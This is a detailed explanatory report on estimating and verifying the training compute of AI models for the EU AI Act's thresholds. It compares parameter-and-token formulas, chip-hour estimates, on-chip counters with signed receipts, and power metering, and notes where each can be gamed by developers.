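| Training Gemma 3 12B itself | 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, plus the teacher's forward passes | 2.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
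| The same, plus training the teacher | 5.80 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The amounts added fit a teacher the size of Gemma 3 27B, the larger model in the same family. Erben and colleagues would use the middle figure. The Commission's guidelines also point to it, since they exclude a parent model's training but generally include computation that contributes to the new model's capabilities. Casper and colleagues would use the last figure. They call excluding the teacher's training the "distillation loophole" and cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model it partly learned from.

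Counting the teacher's training compute closes the loophole but can count the same computation many times. If a company distilled ten small models from one teacher, each model's total would include all of that compute, and some might cross a threshold they would otherwise be far below. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the threshold is meant to measure what went into a model or what the developer did to make it.

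Developers also combine finished models by averaging their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes four specialised versions with another 10²⁴ FLOP each, and merges them. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding up the four versions' totals would count the base four times and give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, Erben and colleagues count only the compute used to train the largest one. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be 10²⁵. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would include the compute used to train all the combined weights, for a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues chose the lower figure for practicality, since combining models may not add much capability. They admit that a developer could use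 their rule to hide compute by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

### What a checker needs

To check a calculation, a regulator needs at least the number of active parameters and the number of tokens for each phase of training. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the lengths of the texts, a diagram of how data moved between models, and a formula for each phase with references to the developer's records. Without a description of the phases, the regulator couldn't tell whether the model generated one answer per question or 16.

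Developers may regard their architectures and dataset sizes as trade secrets, and Erben and colleagues think these are usually more sensitive than records of how fully the chips were used. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must give the Commission's AI Office, on request, technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training process, data and computational resources.

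People outside a closed model's developer have to guess its size and how much data it was trained on. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate the number of parameters in closed models from how many facts they can recall. But even with an exact parameter count, outsiders would not know how many tokens a model was trained on.

Even when a developer publishes the model, the token count is harder to check than the parameter count. Anyone can download the file and count the parameters, but they don't show how much text the model was trained on. If the developer reported only half the tokens, the calculated compute would be half the true figure, and the arithmetic would not reveal the error. An estimate from chip-hours could reveal it, provided that the estimate didn't rely on the same token count.

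## Estimating training compute from chip-hours

A developer that knows how many chips it used, and for how long, can estimate training compute without starting from the model's size or token count. The European Commission gives this formula:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time they ran, in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of one chip, and *U* is utilization. For example, 1,000 H100 chips running for 30 days at 40% utilization perform about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

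This approach is a calculation with one uncertain input, although Erben and colleagues call it "hardware-based measurement". A developer can look up the hours and the peak speed but has to calculate or assume the utilization. A utilization figure that is 20% too high overstates the result by the same percentage.

### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Where the developer finds it | What can go wrong |
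|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and time | Job scheduler or cloud bill | The hours include unrelated work or leave out stages of training |
| Peak speed | Manufacturer's data sheet | The figure is for a different number format |
| Utilization | Calculation from the training log, or an assumption | The calculation relies on the token count, or the assumption doesn't fit the run |

A job scheduler, the program that divides a cluster's chips among users, records which chips each job used and when. Cloud companies keep similar records for billing. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip.

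The developer also has to decide which hours to include. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of language models from AllenAI. The final training runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took another 6.85 million, so an estimate of the final runs' compute based on the cluster's total hours would be 5.6 times too high. AllenAI also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different supercomputer to generate training data. Such computation can count toward the EU's upper threshold, but the main cluster's records would not show it.

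Even the unit can be ambiguous. The supercomputer had AMD chips with two processors each, and Morrison and colleagues counted each processor as a GPU. Multiplying their GPU-hours by the peak speed of a whole chip would double the compute estimate.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, gives about 2 million GPU-hours for the training segments in its logs. This figure leaves out fine-tuning and some other phases. The whole project received 9 million GPU-hours, which includes experiments. The correct total for a legal threshold probably lies between the two figures.

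### Peak speed depends on the number format

Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second is for a 16-bit format called BF16. NVIDIA gives a peak of 1,979 trillion for an 8-bit format called FP8. The EU counts operations in every format equally, so an hour of FP8 training can involve up to twice as many FLOP as an hour in BF16.

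FP8 doubles the chips' peak speed over BF16, but training speeds up by less. When NVIDIA ran Llama 3.1 405B on 2,304 chips, utilization was 54% in BF16 and 43% in FP8, so training was only 1.6 times as fast in FP8. A developer that combined the FP8 utilization with the BF16 peak would estimate half the correct compute for an FP8 run.

The utilization must also be measured against the same peak speed it is multiplied by. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average speed of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100. That is 56% of the 989 trillion on the data sheet, but 70% of 794.5 trillion, roughly the fastest that an H100 multiplies matrices in practice. Either percentage gives the right answer when multiplied by its own peak, but multiplying 70% by the data-sheet peak gives a result 24% too high.

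### Utilization varies widely

Chips fall short of their peak speed mostly because they wait for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilization for language models at 20–60%. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on models for Turkish law, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) give figures at or below the bottom of this range.

| Training run | Chip | Utilization |
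|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B in NVIDIA's BF16 test | H100 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B in Meta's own training | H100 | 38–43% |
| *Mecellem Models*, 1.7 billion parameters | H100 | 20–21% |
| *Mecellem Models*, 4 billion parameters | H100 | 19% |
| Beam, main training while running steadily | B300 | 21% |
| Beam, main training including slow restarts | B300 | 18% |
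| Beam, later training on texts of 32,000 tokens | B300 | 13.7% |

The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples, which would make an estimate for Beam's later training 3.6 times too high. Beam's utilization figure may be low partly because its developers counted six operations per active parameter, which leaves out attention, and attention takes more work on long texts.

Utilization also varies between stages of the same project. When AllenAI trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to generate answers. Applying the pre-training utilization to those chip-hours would greatly overstate the compute.

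### When the two methods give the same answer automatically

Developers normally calculate utilization from the speed at which the model processes text. If a model with *P* parameters trains on *r* tokens per second, the architecture-based formula implies 6 × *P* × *r* operations per second. The chips could perform *N* × *H* at their peak, so

*U* = (6 × *P* × *r*) / (*N* × *H*)

Putting this into the chip-hour formula gives

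*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × (6 × *P* × *r*) / (*N* × *H*) = 6 × *P* × *r* × *L*

The number of chips and their peak speed cancel out. Tokens per second multiplied by seconds is the number of tokens, *D*, so the result is 6 × *P* × *D*, the same as the architecture-based estimate. The two estimates would agree even if the developer used the wrong number of chips or the wrong peak speed, as long as it made the same mistake in both places.

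Published utilization figures commonly come from this kind of calculation. NVIDIA's instructions multiply the operations needed for one text by the number of texts in a training step, then divide by the step's duration, the number of chips and their peak speed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) states that its percentages are "derived from the throughput readings, not separately measured". NVIDIA's operation count is more detailed than six operations per parameter and is about 9% higher for Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because it includes attention. A chip-hour estimate based on NVIDIA's utilization would give NVIDIA's operation count.

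Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens at 40% utilization but reports only 5 trillion. If it calculates utilization from the false token count, it gets 20%, and both compute estimates are half the true figure. A regulator might find 20% suspicious, but several honestly reported results in the table are that low.

Assuming a typical utilization instead, such as 40%, makes the estimate independent of the token count. But utilization in real runs ranges from about 14% to 56%, so the estimate could be almost three times too high or about 30% too low.

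Chip-hours can still set an upper limit on training compute when utilization is unknown, because chips can't exceed their peak speed. One H100 performs at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in BF16, so a developer needs at least 2.8 million H100-hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.4 million in FP8. A model that took fewer hours must be under the threshold, if the developer has reported all the relevant hours.

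A regulator could also measure the utilization by running the developer's training code for a short time on similar hardware. NVIDIA's test runs 50 training steps, which took about 16 minutes in its example. The regulator would need a large cluster, because speed depends on how many chips work together. It could then check the token count by multiplying the tested speed by the hours.

Published figures for Olmo 3 7B allow a similar check. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), each H100 processed about 7,700 tokens per second during pre-training on 5.93 trillion tokens, which implies 214,000 GPU-hours. Two later stages bring the total to about 221,000. Morrison and colleagues give 246,513 hours for all three stages and one round of fine-tuning, so the figures agree to within 12% even before allowing for the fine-tuning and any interruptions. The processing speed is AllenAI's own figure, but outsiders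 can test it because AllenAI publishes its training code.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. At full speed in BF16, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Meta reports utilization of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% when training on long texts.

| Utilization | Where the figure comes from | Training compute | Excess over 6 × *P* × *D* |
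|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Meta, long texts | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| 41% | Meta, 16,384 chips | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 19% |
| 43% | Meta, 8,192 chips | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
| 50% | The Commission's usual assumption | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 45% |
| 54% | NVIDIA's test | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 56% |

All of these results are far above the EU's upper threshold, so the choice of method makes no legal difference for this model. But even with Meta's own utilization figures, the chip-hour estimate is 10–25% higher than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP given by the simple formula.

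Attention explains some of the excess, since the detailed count that includes it is 4.06 × 10²⁵.

Lost time could explain much of the rest. In one 54-day period, training stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults. Meta said its chips spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If the published hours include the interruptions but the 41% utilization figure excludes them, the estimate should be multiplied by about 0.9. That lowers it from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 4.05 × 10²⁵, almost exactly the detailed count.

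That match may be partly luck. Meta gave 90% only as a minimum, and Erben and colleagues estimate that chip failures reduced utilization by only about 1%. The published hours may also include fine-tuning and generating the sample answers used for it, since Meta describes the hours as the total time "required for training each model". If Meta calculated its utilization from tokens per second, as developers usually do, the match is not independent evidence that its token count is right.

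### Model H

The Commission's guidelines estimate the training compute of eight unnamed models with very roughly a billion parameters each. Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the lower threshold of 10²³.

Model H is probably Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission doesn't identify the model, but its figures match those on Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* page, which lists 1.23 billion parameters and 370,000 training hours on the same type of chip.

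Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the architecture-based estimate is

6 × (1.23 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

This is about a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the lower threshold. Utilization would have to be only 5% for the formula and the hours to agree.

The assumed 50% utilization is probably too high for such a small model. At the 20% utilization in *Mecellem Models*, Llama 3.2 1B's chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, still four times the result from the formula.

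Meta distilled the small model from the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which may explain more of the gap. If the 8B model had processed all 9 trillion tokens, its forward passes would have taken about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as training the small model. However, Meta lists 86,000 hours for generating such outputs in a separate column, so the 370,000 hours probably don't include that work. They certainly can't include running the 70B model on every token, because that alone would have required 96% utilization.

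Meta also pruned the model, removing parts of a larger network. If some of the 370,000 hours went into training before the pruning was complete, that training used more than 1.23 billion parameters. Attention on long texts, several rounds of fine-tuning and idle time could also have added to the hours. Meta doesn't publish enough detail to show how much each contributed.

The Commission's reasons for choosing 10²³ don't depend on Model H, because six of its other seven examples are at or above that figure. Model H matters more as a warning about the method, since a developer who assumed a generic utilization for a similar model could conclude that the model was far over the threshold when the simple formula would put it below.

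### Comparing the methods across 23 models

Few developers publish enough information to compare the two methods. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found usable GPU-hours for only 131 of the models in Epoch AI's database, or 15%. For another 103 models, it calculated the hours from training compute. Those hours can't be used to check the compute, because multiplying them by the chips' speed would return the original figure.

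Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. For a model one standard deviation above the average, they would differ by a factor of about 2.1.

The two sets of estimates had an R² of 0.897, so one accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other. The estimates agree less precisely than this suggests, because R² is higher when a sample contains both very small and very large models. If the fit used logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, typical errors would still be about a factor of two. The agreement is also weaker evidence if developers calculated some of the utilization figures from token counts.

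### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator compare their geometric mean with the threshold. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If the estimates are *a* and 1.4*a*, it is

√(*a* × 1.4*a*) ≈ 1.18*a*

They describe this as reducing the difference from 1.4 to 1.18. But 1.18 is only the ratio of the average to the lower estimate, not a measure of the average's accuracy. The average is 18% too high if the lower estimate is correct and about 15% too low if the higher one is.

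More generally, if one estimate is correct and the other is too high by a factor of *k*, the geometric mean is too high by a factor of √*k*, which halves the error on a logarithmic scale. If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, the geometric mean of its two estimates is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the simple formula were right, this average would be about three times too high and would wrongly put the model above the threshold.

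Averaging works better for random errors. If the two methods have independent errors of the same typical size on a logarithmic scale, averaging their estimates on that scale reduces the typical error by about 30%. But if one method's typical error is more than about 1.7 times (√3) the other's, the average is less accurate than the better method alone. A detailed architecture-based count is often accurate to within several percent for an ordinary model, so averaging it with a chip-hour estimate that assumes a generic utilization would probably make it less accurate.

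The proposal could also let developers lower their totals. Suppose a model's true training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the architecture-based estimate is correct. If the developer chose a utilization that was a third too low, the chip-hour estimate would be 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The geometric mean of the two estimates would then be 0.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the upper threshold.

The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller estimate. The two means are nearly equal when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4. For Model H, the harmonic mean would be 1.2 × 10²³, little more than half the geometric mean.

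Erben and colleagues would also compare the two estimates to detect false reports. They suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Model H's estimates differ by a factor of 9.9, so they would narrowly pass. Under this limit, a developer could report only a fifth of its tokens and still pass, even if the chip-hour estimate was independent and accurate.

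### Why the study prefers chip-hours

Erben and colleagues want both estimates but mainly recommend chip-hours for regulation. They argue that the method is simple, works with any training technique and lets developers keep their architectures and datasets secret. A cloud company could confirm the hours from its own records, but it usually has no record of how many tokens a model processed.

There is a fairly strong case that reporting chip-hours keeps a model's parameter and token counts secret. If a developer reports its chip-hours and a utilization based on throughput, a regulator can work out the product of parameters and tokens but not either number separately.

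The method can count chip-hours for any training technique, but the utilization figure may not cover all the computation. If most of a model's chip-hours go to generating answers for reinforcement learning, the scheduler's log includes those hours. But if the developer calculates utilization only from the tokens used to update the model, the estimate leaves out the operations that generated the answers. The developer would have to calculate a separate utilization for generating them.

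Chip-hours are also hard to divide when a rule counts only some computation. Erben and colleagues note that when several programs share a chip, current tools can't measure each program's utilization. They therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. But the Commission excludes several, such as training separate models to score answers. A developer that ran this work on the same chips would need another way to subtract it.

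Confirmation from cloud companies also has limits. Some AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also split its training between several providers, none of which would see the full number of hours. If it paid to generate training data with another company's model, its own chip-hours would not include that work.

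## Counting operations inside the chip

A chip-hour estimate depends on a utilization figure that developers usually calculate from the token count. A counter inside the chip could measure utilization independently of that count. Current chips have such counters, but engineers designed them for finding bugs and speeding up programs, and a chip's owner can falsify the readings.

### What current chips record

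NVIDIA's H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several quantities that a regulator could meter.

| Quantity | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
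| Uses of the arithmetic units | Operations the chip executed | Which model they were for |
| Clock cycles | The most operations the chip could have executed | How busy the arithmetic units were |
| Memory traffic | Movement of parameters, activations and training data | How many operations used each number |
| Traffic between chips | Whether the chips were working together | How much work each chip did |

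O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument that clock cycles are a good choice for a single meter because they are fairly easy to count and harder to tamper with. In BF16, the H100's 528 arithmetic units perform at most about 541,000 operations per cycle, so the cycle count sets an upper limit on operations. To get the actual number, a regulator would still have to multiply that limit by utilization. A clock-cycle meter is therefore a more reliable record of chip-hours, but it still doesn't measure utilization.

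Counting uses of the arithmetic units avoids this problem, but the count can include operations that the mathematics doesn't require. Chips multiply tables of numbers in fixed-size blocks, and programs fill any incomplete blocks with zeros. If the blocks are 128 numbers wide, the zeros enlarge two 1,000-by-1,000 tables to 1,024 by 1,024, and the chip executes about 7% more operations to multiply them.

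Developers can also count operations with a profiler, a program that records what another program does. Some profilers calculate the operations from the size of each multiplication that the training program requests, which automates the architecture-based estimate. Others read the chip's counters. A chip can usually record only a few quantities at once, so these profilers may have to repeat a calculation several times, and developers mostly use them on short samples.

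A short sample can be enough because training repeats nearly the same step many times. If every batch for Llama 3.1 405B had held 16 million tokens, each step would have taken about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations by the simple formula, and the run would have taken 975,000 steps. A profiler could confirm the operations per step, but the number of steps would still come from Meta's records.

Counters don't show what an operation was for, because a multiplication is the same whether the chip is training a model, testing it or answering a customer's question. A meter on AllenAI's main cluster would have combined the final training of Olmo 3 with all the experiments and failed runs in one total.

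### Model operations and hardware operations

Chips often execute more operations than the training algorithm requires, mostly to save memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. In Llama 3.1 405B, storing just one list of 16,384 numbers per token for each of the 126 layers would take about 34 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens, and each layer produces several such lists. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold part of the model.

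Developers can spread the activations over many chips. They can also have the chips discard the activations and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, which takes two more operations per parameter per token. The total rises from six to eight:

8 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ model operations, the ones the algorithm requires, for the same model. The larger figure counts hardware operations, which are all the operations the chips execute, including repeats. It illustrates full recomputation and is not a report of what Meta did.

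The EU excludes recomputation, so a regulator would have to subtract it from a meter reading. Without the correction, full recomputation would make the reading 33% too high, slightly more than the 30% error the EU allows. A model that took 8 × 10²⁴ model operations would be measured at 1.07 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put it above the upper threshold.

The regulator couldn't apply the same correction to every model, because developers can recompute all the activations, some of them or none. It would need the training code or the developer's records to know how much to subtract. A dishonest developer could exploit the correction. If a run took 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations with no recomputation, but the developer claimed full recomputation, the regulator would subtract a quarter and get 9.75 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

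Utilization can also be measured in either model operations or hardware operations. A run that reaches 40% of peak speed in model operations reaches about 53% in hardware operations if it recomputes all its activations. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and by 53% gives hardware operations, so anyone using a published utilization figure needs to know which type of operation it is based on.

Chips also repeat work after a crash, because training restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If each of the 466 interruptions that Meta reported in 54 days had erased five minutes of completed work, the chips would have repeated about 3% of the period's training, and a counter would have counted those operations twice.

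### Adding up the work of many chips

Even an accurate total for a data centre doesn't show how much computation went into one model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that claims to use 20% of its computation for training and the rest for serving customers, but actually uses all of it for one training run. The true training compute would be five times the claimed amount.

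*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG that would connect operations to a particular model. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure. When the chip sends out an intermediate result, the processor would attach a signed receipt showing how much computation went into it. The processors could then work out the total for the finished model by tracing the receipts back to the random numbers that its weights started from.

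Petrie and Aarne sketch how this could work across a cluster:

1. Each chip switches off and on again to erase any data it holds. Its guarantee processor takes a new identification number and sets its count to zero.
2. The processor counts the chip's operations. It also keeps a log with a separate line for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor sends the whole log with it.
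4. The receiving processor copies any lines that its own log lacks. If both logs have a line for the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

The log has a separate line for each chip, and the sum of the lines is the total computation behind the data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a running total, B would return a count of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 a second time to get 5,000. With separate lines, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly add up to 3,000.

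The error from a running total would grow quickly in real training because chips exchange results at every step. If two chips did equal work and added each other's totals after each step, the running total would be about 100 times too high after ten steps.

The logs would be small. Each line needs 16 bytes for the identification number and 12 for the count, so a log covering a million chips would take roughly 30 megabytes. For the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B, it would take less than half a megabyte. A record of every calculation would be much larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to it every second.

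The log is only as accurate as the count from each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking the count from the chip's existing counters, the programs sent to it or its power use. The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the calculations to check whether the chip did what the developer declared. At the speed they suggest, it could repeat about one in 192. If the developer had misdescribed 1,000 calculations, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.5%.

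### What the receipts could miss

The main unsolved problem is data from outside the cluster. A developer could train a model up to some limit, save it, and bring it back into the cluster disguised as training data, with no receipts attached. The model would be easy to hide because it is much smaller than the training data. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the size of its training text.

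Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. An auditor could inspect the outside data and sign a digital fingerprint of it, which the guarantee processor would check. Alternatively, the processor could accept only data whose fingerprint had existed for several months. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and the delay three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting. But a long delay would also block honest uses of fresh data, such as learning from conversations with users.

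Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable. Even if it is solved, the receipts would not cover the same computation as the EU's rule. If a separate model scores answers during reinforcement learning, its scores influence the final model, so the receipts would include the computation used to train the scoring model. The European Commission excludes that computation, but it counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data that the developer then discards. The receipts could miss such computation if a chip never sends the results.

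Developers might also want to prove that they had not trained an undeclared model. They could use compute accounting, which means showing that their declared work adds up to everything their chips did. For example, 20,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If receipts accounted for 12 million of them, the remaining 2.4 million would be too few for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16, but enough for one in FP8, which needs at least 1.4 million. To rule out both runs, the developer would have to account for more than 13 million chip-hours, or about 90% of the total.

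### What would make a reading trustworthy

A regulator can't rely on the counters in current chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings. The accuracy of some counters is also unknown. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's documentation gives no accuracy for the total-energy counter in the chip used in its A100.

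Monfared and colleagues tested a way to check whether a chip is busy without trusting its counters. A verifier sends the chip a large multiplication and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is doing other work. The tests use power and chip time. The researchers describe them as rough indicators, and they don't count the chip's operations.

A trustworthy meter would need at least four things.

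Each chip would hold a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign its readings. A regulator could use the matching public key to confirm which chip had produced a reading and that nobody had changed it. The signature would not prove that the reading was correct, because a chip with a faulty counter would sign incorrect readings too.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Attackers can sometimes get around this by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the signature.

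A tamper-resistant enclosure could have a fine mesh of wires in its walls, so that drilling changes the electrical resistance and makes the device erase its keys. The enclosure would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip. Petrie and Aarne believe that attackers working for a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, although they don't know what it would cost per chip.

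Rival governments would both need to trust the chip maker, which could build in a false counter or a secret way to read data. They might therefore insist on a public design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could also use guarantee processors from several manufacturers and check that the results agree.

Signed readings from some chips also don't prove that a developer has reported all its chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest checking which chips exchange data with each other, but a developer could still split its training between data centres.

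How much security the meters need depends on who might cheat. Petrie and Aarne suggest that software with modest hardware protection may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break that protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly recommends adapting existing counters where cloud companies cooperate, and reserving sealed guarantee processors for agreements that need more assurance. The EU has the easier task because it can demand information and fine developers.

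### What exists in late 2026

On-chip metering for regulators is still at the research stage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures power.

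Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and widespread deployment would take another four years, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If they started in January 2027, meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Adding guarantee processors to existing equipment could be faster, for example by replacing the network card, which already handles data passing between servers.

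NVIDIA's Confidential Computing feature encrypts data and helps prove which software a chip is running, but NVIDIA doesn't promise that it will resist advanced physical attacks. By 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on signed records of the software and data used to train a model. An auditor could use these records to check a calculation of training compute, but they don't measure the compute directly.

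Location tracking is much further along. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

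NVIDIA's announcement describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify chips' identity and location, and doesn't mention counting operations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that the company gave no starting date for the requirement and that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

American legislation also concentrates on smuggling. In early December 2026, Congress was considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the law taking effect. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the definition includes periodic inspections of the buyer's site. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip.

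The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if the company can, proving how many operations went into a model is harder than tracking a chip's location.

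### Cost, confidentiality and new security holes

The extra circuits might need only a small share of a chip's transistors. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would spread 10,000 small metering blocks over a chip, using at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Protecting the data could use more of the chip's resources. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic over the H100's fastest links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, although dedicated circuits could do it more efficiently.

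They suggest that developers might normally accept a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. For a $10 billion data centre, 1–2% is $100–200 million, which is hard to justify if a developer could calculate its training compute from existing records. Sealed enclosures would also make repairs harder. Operators could install spare chips inside each one but would have to pay for those too.

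Developers may worry that the meters would reveal trade secrets. The guarantee processors could combine their receipts privately and report only that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing its size, its data or the exact total. This works better for an upper limit than for the EU's reporting rule, which requires developers above the threshold to give a figure and explain it.

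The most serious objection is that a guarantee processor could become a target. It would have access to everything entering and leaving the chip, and some versions could disable the chip. An attacker who took control of it might steal a model or shut down a data centre. Petrie and colleagues would make the design public and keep the self-destruct mechanism separate, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They would also have several parties control updates, so that no single government or company could change the rules.

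A government could also abuse the system to monitor or restrict legitimate work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend limiting verification to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and being cautious about devices that can enforce rules as well as check them. A meter that only reports would be safer in this respect, and it would be enough for a rule like the AI Act's, which doesn't forbid crossing its thresholds.

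## Inferring computation from power use

A regulator that doesn't trust a developer's chips could put a meter on the cable that powers their server. Every operation uses energy, so the meter's readings give some evidence of how much the chips computed. Unlike data from a chip's own counters and signed receipts, these readings don't pass through hardware or software that the developer controls.

Baker and colleagues also see practical advantages in meters, which regulators could add to existing data centres without replacing any chips and which are simple enough for both sides to inspect. However, precise results might take one meter per chip, and one estimate put NVIDIA's shipments of H100s at 1.5–2 million in 2024 alone. One meter per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

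### From watts to operations

The basic relationship is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is power that doesn't go into computing, such as power lost when current leaks through idle circuits. Engineers state the energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

Suppose a meter shows a chip drawing 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. With that same reading, the other 220 watts could power 220 trillion operations per second if each operation takes 1 pJ, or 110 trillion if each takes 2 pJ.

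Energy per operation is a conversion factor, like the emission factor in a fuel calculation, but it varies by far more than the roughly 7% by which emission factors differ between coals. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports 0.79 to 19.5 pJ per operation on a single NVIDIA A100 chip, a factor of 25.

The researchers had the chip multiply tables of numbers under 60 combinations of conditions, then divided the energy it used by the known number of operations.

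| What varied | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Where on the chip the numbers were stored | 1.04 |
| Clock speed and voltage | about 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

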